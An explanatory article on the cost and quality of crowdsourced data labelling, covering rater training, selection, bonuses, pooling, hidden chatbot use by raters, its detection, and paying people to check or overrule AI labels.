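Another option is to pay someone to check the labels afterwards. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) studied this for the task of outlining surgical instruments in images from keyhole operations. They bought 57,648 outlined images from Mechanical Turk and from four labelling companies, where experienced staff correct the raters' work before delivery. These corrections improved the typical score by less than 2% at best, and at two of the companies they made no difference when raters and checkers had detailed instructions. Adding detail and example pictures to the instructions helped far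 more. The checkers had the same instructions as the raters, so they were unlikely to notice mistakes caused by gaps in those instructions.

The choice of workforce mattered too. About 20% of the work from Mechanical Turk was spam, even though Rädsch and colleagues had admitted only raters with a 98% approval rate and more than 5,000 completed tasks. The companies delivered no spam, and their median price was 61.1% lower. Outlining instruments takes little interpretation, so the companies' advantage may not extend to judging toxicity or truth.

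### Training raters who then leave

Training raters isn't worthwhile if they don't stay. Scholman, Pyatkin and colleagues (2022) had this problem on Prolific in *Design Choices in Crowdsourcing Discourse Relation Annotations*. Their raters had to identify the unstated link between two sentences, such as cause or contrast. One group did this by inserting a linking phrase and another by forming a question and answer.

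The researchers ran three studies, with no selection, with selection and training, and with selection alone. The table shows how well the pooled labels for one article agreed with expert labels, using Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient for two sets of labels:

| Raters | Linking phrase | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not selected | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Selected and trained | 0.61 | 0.47 |
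| Selected only | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Selected only, without the worst performers | 0.58 | 0.45 |

Scholman and colleagues conclude that selection alone can produce labels of similar quality to training, if the requester keeps monitoring the raters. But the last row makes selection look better than it should, because they removed raters who had agreed with the experts on less than 40% of this article and then measured agreement on the same article. A fair test would have used a new one. The articles also had only about 20 items each, so one changed label moves raw agreement by about five percentage points.

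Selection alone also included some teaching, because the selection task gave immediate feedback. Raters using linking phrases improved from 57% agreement with the experts in the first half to 64% in the second. Raters also needed some university education and had to say that they wanted more of this work.

The cost figures are more convincing. Allowing for dropouts, a pool of ten trained raters cost £160.48, compared with £36 for ten selected raters. Of the 88 people who took the recruitment task in the study with training, 46 dropped out, 23 were removed for poor work and 19 completed everything. Many left after receiving a £2 bonus for finishing the training, so the researchers moved the bonus to the end of the paid work.

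Raters earned £1.88 per article, or about 9p per label. If a trained rater labels five articles and then leaves, recruitment and training add about 16p to each of the 100 labels, more than doubling its cost. If the same rater stays for 1,000 labels, recruitment and training add less than 2p per label.

### What does each method cost per label?

Mitra and colleagues point out that a requester pays for screening and training once per rater, whereas schemes such as the Bayesian Truth Serum take extra work on every item. In this worked example, raters earn $15 an hour and take a minute per label, so each label costs 25 cents. The table shows what each method would add to the cost of an item with one rater:

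| Method | Each rater does 5 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice lasting 3.5 minutes | 18 cents | 0.9 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Test of ten items with a pass mark of eight | $1.20 | 6 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Bonus that doubles pay, earned on 70% of labels | 18 cents | 18 cents | 18 cents |
| Two more raters per item | 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents |

The test is expensive for short jobs because the requester also pays the applicants who fail. In the mixed pool from the earlier example, applicants answer about 24 test items for every rater admitted, which costs about $6. If that rater labels only five items, the requester would have spent less by buying four extra labels for each item instead.

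Even the cheapest method wastes money if it doesn't address the main source of error. Suppose the only problem in one job is rater noise. Raters understand the codebook but make random mistakes, so each is right 70% of the time on every item, and practice doesn't help. In a second job, raters are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the items, but only 10% of the time on the rest, which depend on a rule that most raters misread. Average accuracy is again 70%, but practice raises accuracy on those items from 10% to 65%.

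| | Cost per item, 5 labels per rater | Cost per item, 100 labels per rater | Accuracy with random slips | Accuracy with a misread rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 25 cents | 25 cents | 70% | 70% |
| One rater with practice | 43 cents | 26 cents | 70% | 84% |
| Three raters | 75 cents | 75 cents | 78% | 74% |
| Three raters with practice | $1.28 | 78 cents | 78% | 91% |

If raters' errors are random slips, the requester should skip practice and pay for more raters, however long they stay. If raters misread a rule, practice should come first, even if each rater does only five labels. Practice also makes pooling more useful in this case, because most raters then get the previously misread items right and voting no longer makes the labels on those items worse. Two extra raters add seven points after practice, compared with four before it.

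If raters understand the rule but don't search for evidence, a bonus may be a better choice than a majority vote. A convincing false post is likely to fool most people who don't search, so their errors won't be independent and the vote may fail on exactly the posts that matter. In Panizza and colleagues' experiment, a bonus raised accuracy from 64.6% to 71.2% and cost about 50p per judgement on average, though a smaller one might also have worked. If errors were independent, a majority of three raters without a bonus would also be right 71% of the time, and the two extra 33-second judgements would cost only about 15p at the study's hourly rate.

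A few people often do most of the labelling, so the average number of labels per rater can be a misleading guide to the cost of practice. Suppose 100 people produce 1,000 labels, with ten of them doing 80 each and the other 90 doing two or three each. Giving everyone practice at the start would cost $87.50, or about 9 cents per label. If the requester instead let people label a few items first and offered practice only to those who wanted to continue, training the ten who stayed would cost $8.75. Even if the requester threw away the 200 labels from the people who left and bought them again from the trained raters for $50, the total would be $58.75, which is less than the cost of training everyone.

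## What happens when raters rely on an AI?

All these calculations assume that raters judge the items themselves. But a rater can now paste a comment into a chatbot and submit its answer without telling the requester. Some requesters also openly show raters an AI's suggested label and ask them to correct any mistakes. The main problem with hidden copying is detecting it. When raters are shown suggested labels from an AI that is nearly always right, they have little motivation to check them, because checking is tedious and rarely changes anything.

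Copying the AI's answer can improve a label if the AI is more accurate than the rater. But the requester has paid for a person's judgement and could have got the AI's answer directly, probably for less. If the requester wanted the rater's own opinion, the AI's answer is useless.

### How common is hidden AI use?

The widely reported estimate that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk raters use AI comes from a small experiment. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 raters $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries, and it flagged 21 of the 46 summaries, or 15 when only those scored as at least 98% likely to be ChatGPT's were counted. Given the small sample, the true share could have been from 20% to 61%. Summarising is also an especially tempting task to hand to a chatbot,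 because chatbots can easily do what people find laborious.

Two years later, suspected AI use differed greatly between two platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open questions, or admitted to using AI. They suspected 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, which has since closed. All of them had approval rates above 98%, so that filter did little to keep AI users out.

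*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had seen responses that they believed an AI had written. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. These are shares of researchers rather than of responses, and they leave out any AI use that the researchers didn't notice. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

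### Why is copying harder to spot in simple labels?

The signs of AI use that the 44 researchers mentioned most often were an AI-like writing style in free text and unusually fast work, each named by 28 of them. But speed may be a poor guide. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took longer than everyone else, with a median of about ten minutes compared with about six, although the difference was not statistically significant.

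Odd questions were better at separating suspected AI users from other people. When Xu and Malkin asked what shape a red ball is, most suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". They also asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 people.

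A label such as "toxic" has no writing style that could reveal AI use, so the requester has to look at the rater's behaviour instead. In their August 2026 study of distress in Reddit posts, Aquilina and colleagues told raters not to use AI, and their website flagged anyone who copied the text of a post. They report that 38% of the people who started were flagged during screening, before the paid work.

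That figure probably overestimates AI use, because people also copy text to look up a word. In Xu and Malkin's main comparisons, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted something at least once, and Xu and Malkin did not treat one instance alone as suspicious. But a rater who photographs the screen and shows the picture to a chatbot leaves no trace of copying.

Some AI systems can operate a web browser on their own. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven of them with human users and found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished them from people more reliably than technical details of the browser did. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of AI agents passed a video attention check. These checks can keep out software working alone, but a person can pass them and then copy every label from a chatbot.

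When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to be using AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation. Asking people not to use AI costs nothing. On Prolific, none of the 50 people who were asked seemed to use it, compared with four of the 50 who weren't asked. Those numbers are too small to prove that the request worked.

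Raters wrongly suspected of using AI can also lose pay. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written responses, 17 had rejected the work. Velutharambath and colleagues warn against punishing raters over unreliable signals. Researchers who exclude doubtful labels but still pay for them protect the data without leaving honest raters unpaid.

### How copying defeats each method

Anyone whose chatbot can answer a practice test can pass it, and feedback can't teach a rater who doesn't read it. Tests still catch some people who use AI for only part of the work. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, although all three chatbots the researchers tested got it right. Perhaps the suspected users who got it wrong used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. A requester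 can't count on this in a labelling job, where the work is multiple choice and raters may use AI for that too.

A bonus for accuracy can encourage raters to copy an AI's answers. Suppose a careful rater is right 80% of the time, and the AI is right 85% of the time and takes a few seconds. The rater earns more by copying, and a larger bonus increases the advantage of copying. Hidden gold items don't help unless they include items that the AI gets wrong.

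Pooling suffers because raters who copy the same AI all make the same mistakes. With the same accuracy figures, five raters per item, and errors that are independent except among copiers, the results are:

| Raters who copy the AI, out of five | Accuracy of the majority label |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| One | 95% |
| Two | 92% |
| Three or more | 85% |

A single copier does no harm in this example, because the AI is slightly more accurate than a person and makes different mistakes. With three copiers, the majority label is always the AI's. Agreement between raters also rises, so the requester may believe quality has improved. If the requester then removes raters who often disagree with the majority, the two who did the work themselves will go first. The Dawid-Skene model can also overestimate the copiers' accuracy because they agree with each other.

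### Rewarding what the AI can't supply

Paying for agreement beyond chance, as Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed, fails if raters share a shortcut, and asking an AI is a convenient one. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, suggest a correction for requesters who can get AI labels for the same items. Raters still gain points when their labels for the same item match and lose points when their labels for different items match, but the requester now compares only items to which the AI gave the same label.

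In the earlier example of peer prediction, half the comments were mild and half were sharp. Suppose the AI calls 80% of the sharp comments toxic and 80% of the mild ones harmless. The average scores are then:

| Comments compared | Honest raters | Raters who all copy the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any two comments | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Two comments with the same AI label | 0.05 | 0 |

Raters who copy the AI give the same answer to every comment it calls toxic, so they lose a point for every point they gain. Honest raters keep a positive score because they notice differences between comments that the AI labels the same way.

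Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on real labels after replacing some of the raters with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters submitted GPT-4's answers, some answered at random and others usually gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original rater would score higher than a randomly chosen cheater:

| Method | Toxicity labels | Preferences between AI responses |
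|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement with other raters | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Agreement beyond chance, given the AI's label | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The new method made little difference on toxicity but a large difference on preferences. It works best when the requester uses the same model as the cheaters, because another model's labels explain less of the cheaters' agreement. It could give a low score to an honest rater whose opinions the AI predicts well, so a low score is a reason to check someone's work more closely, not proof of copying.

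### Do raters catch an AI's mistakes?

When requesters supply the AI's label themselves, they want raters to correct it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, raters readily adopted an AI's suggestions, but the tasks were subjective, so it is hard to say whether they were wrong to do so. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known answers. On Prolific, 2,784 people compared figures for greenhouse gas emissions with tables from company reports and judged whether each figure was correct. They were told that the figures came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them to control the errors.

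Everyone checked ten figures. The researchers scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong, and randomly varied three features of the task:

| Feature | Effect on the last seven answers |
|---|---|
| The first three figures were all correct or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
| People who rejected a figure had to enter the right one | Fewer rejections; accuracy of 68%, compared with 66% without this requirement |
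| The most accurate 10% of people would earn a £0.75 bonus | No meaningful effect |

People who had to enter the right figure accepted more wrong figures, as one would expect if they were avoiding extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was no lower. The two-point advantage disappeared when the analysis adjusted for other characteristics.

The bonus may have been too small to matter. People earned £1.95 for the task, and a one-in-ten chance of another 75p was worth 7.5p on average. Many may also have thought they could not reach the top 10%. More effort might not have helped much. People caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Practice on those rules seems more promising than a larger bonus.

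In a study by Beck and colleagues, people with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate. This doesn't prove that making raters more sceptical would improve their work, because fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about AI and the study did not assign attitudes at random.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell whether the suggestions made people more or less accurate. The suggestions also contained far more errors than a good AI would make. Someone who rejected all seven figures would have scored 57%, not far below the actual average. Real checkers may see dozens of correct labels between errors, which makes it harder for them to stay alert and harder to pay them for doing so.

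### Why does a better AI make checking more expensive?

As an AI becomes more reliable, it costs more to motivate someone to check it properly. Two business-school professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, their school's online publication, they argue that an organisation may therefore rationally delay using a better AI, do without human checking, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

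Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. In their model, the AI's label is wrong with probability *p*, and the rater chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1. In a simple case, *e* is also the chance that the rater corrects an error, and the effort costs her *e*²/2. She never spoils a correct label. If the requester pays a reward *R* for every correct label, her expected gain per item is

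**R × (1 − p + p × e) − e²/2**

A little more effort increases her expected pay at a rate of *R* × *p* and her cost at a rate of *e*. She therefore chooses *e* = *R* × *p*, and the requester has to offer *R* = *e*/*p*. To make her correct half of the AI's errors, the requester must pay:

| AI's error rate | Reward per correct label | Expected pay per item | Accuracy without and with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
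| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 90%, 95% |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 99%, 99.5% |

Her effort costs her only 0.125 per item in either case. The reward has to be so large because she would earn nearly all of it by accepting every label without checking it. With an error rate of 1%, she would get full pay for no effort 99% of the time.

Paying only for a random sample of labels doesn't solve this. If the requester checks one label in ten, the reward for a correct one must be ten times as high to produce the same effort. Yin, Su and Li prove lower bounds on expected pay for a rater who cares only about her average earnings. If each correct label adds the same amount to her pay, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. For other payments that rise with accuracy, it must grow at least with the logarithm of 1/*p*, which is slower but still has no upper limit as the AI approaches perfection.

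A requester can reduce the problem by paying only for perfect batches. In the same model, with an error rate of 1% and 100 items per batch, paying about 82 for a batch without mistakes would lead raters to make the same effort, at an average cost of about 0.50 per item. But the requester would need to know the right answers to all 100 items, and a single impossible item would make effort on the batch pointless. If the AI improved, the batches would have to grow to keep the cost down.

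### Planting errors for raters to find

Yin, Su and Li propose deliberately showing raters some wrong AI labels and paying a bonus for each one they correct. If a share *ρ* of items contain planted errors and the bonus is *b*, the rater's expected gain from the scheme is

**ρ × b × e − e²/2**

She now chooses *e* = *ρ* × *b*, which no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. With planted errors in 5% of items and a bonus of 10, she again corrects half of the errors. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per item, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 1%. Basic pay and the cost of preparing the planted items are extra.

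If the requester picks gold items at random, the AI will be right on nearly all of them, so a rater who accepts every AI label will earn nearly all of the bonuses. To reward raters for checking the AI's labels, the requester has to choose gold items that the AI labelled wrongly.

Planted errors limit what the requester must pay for careful checking, but they can't make real errors more common. If five of every 100 items are planted, the other 95 are real work. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the rater corrects about 4.8 real errors per 100 items, and the requester pays about 5 in bonuses for each. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, she corrects about one real error per 200 items, and the requester pays about 53 for each. Whether that is worth paying depends on the harm an uncorrected error would do. It may be worth it for a missed threat but not for a mislabelled product listing.

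The proof also relies on strong assumptions about raters. It assumes they know the AI's error rate, the share of planted errors and how their effort affects their chance of finding an error. It also assumes they choose how hard to work before knowing which items contain planted errors, and that with full effort they find every mistake. By contrast, Beck and colleagues' participants often rejected correct figures and missed most errors that depended on the reporting rules.

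The scheme's success could therefore depend heavily on which errors are planted. If most are confused digits, raters may learn to look for those and ignore the rules. Yin, Su and Li suggest either altering correct AI labels or reusing genuine mistakes that earlier raters corrected. Genuine mistakes look more natural, but a collection of them will leave out any kind that nobody has noticed. An expert could add examples of those.

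Yin, Su and Li tested their method on real survey and protein data with simulated raters. They report budget savings of about 80% and 70%, but these depend on their assumptions about how raters respond to pay. A trial with people would need to compare planted errors with ordinary accuracy pay and measure how many of the AI's real mistakes each group catches.

### Paying people to overrule the AI

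Another approach is to pay raters extra for working without the AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested this with 180 people on Prolific, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. They saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one themselves. Each of the three groups could earn at most £1.80 from correct answers:

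| Pay for a correct answer | Share of AI answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for answering without the AI | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for answering without the AI when its confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

People responded to the money, but many of those who could always earn the bonus defeated its purpose by choosing to answer for themselves and then giving the AI's answer. Some did so because they agreed with the AI, and a few said they wanted the bonus.

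The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that both changes were statistically significant, but each was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A conventional comparison with 60 people in each group is far too small to detect an effect of that size. The targeted bonus seemed more useful on images where people tend to outperform the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%, but this result also needs a larger test.

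Targeting effort makes sense if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, because raters could then check the doubtful labels carefully and accept the rest. Targeting fails when the AI is confident but wrong. For example, an AI that treats every factual statement in the tap-water article as correct might be very confident that the headline is fair, and no rater would earn a bonus for noticing the insinuation.

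### Are AI labels as good as a crowd's?

If checking costs too much, a requester may consider using only AI labels. A fair test compares the AI with the pooled answers of a well-run crowd, not with a single careless rater. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for the AI of that time in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. They asked 415 Mechanical Turk raters to decide whether passages from research abstracts described the background, purpose, method or findings, or something else. The raters had passed a test, and the researchers removed poor performers between batches. Each of the 3,177 passages received 20 labels on each of two versions of the website.

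The best of eight methods for pooling the crowd's labels was 81.5% accurate, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4 alone. Adding GPT-4's label to the crowd's raised accuracy to 87.5% with one method and 87.0% with another, but the other six still did not beat GPT-4 alone. The crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

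He, Huang and colleagues collected the crowd's labels in August and September 2023, a few months after Veselovsky and colleagues found signs of widespread AI use on the same platform. Some of the human labels may therefore have come from a chatbot. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so its narrow lead is weak evidence of how today's models would compare.

An AI can also resemble a human rater without being accurate. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one person at a time with an AI model and checked whether Krippendorff's alpha changed. The model passed their test of equivalence to a person on film ratings but failed it on statements that PolitiFact had checked. The test doesn't use an answer key, so neither result shows how accurate the model was. The model could have failed on the PolitiFact statements because the people rated them wrongly.

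Aquilina and colleagues (2026) found that newer models still made systematic errors. They compared AI labels with those of raters who shared the identity of the Reddit community concerned. When these raters saw no distress or only mild distress in a post, open-weight models, which anyone can download, agreed with them 31–44% of the time, and most of the errors were overestimates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also overestimated distress in such posts, while Claude Opus 4 was more cautious. Human outsiders showed no such tendency. They overestimated distress in 18% of posts and underestimated it in 19%.

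In the error model, several of these AI models share a group offset, so a vote among them would not remove it. Telling the models which community a post came from reduced the overestimates but sometimes produced underestimates. The researchers used another AI model to help select posts with signs of distress, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so a requester would need to repeat the comparison.

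A small pilot can test whether an AI would help with a particular job. The requester could have raters and the AI separately label 200 items that already have trusted answers, then see which items each gets wrong. If they make different mistakes, the AI's label is worth adding as another vote. If the AI correctly labels every item the raters do, and others too, the raters add nothing to accuracy. This test doesn't work for opinions, where an AI can at best predict what people would say.

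Raters should give their labels before they see the AI's. Their errors are then more likely to stay independent, and the requester can investigate items where they and the AI disagree. Yu and colleagues found mislabelled tweets this way. If raters start from the AI's answer, many of those disagreements will never appear.
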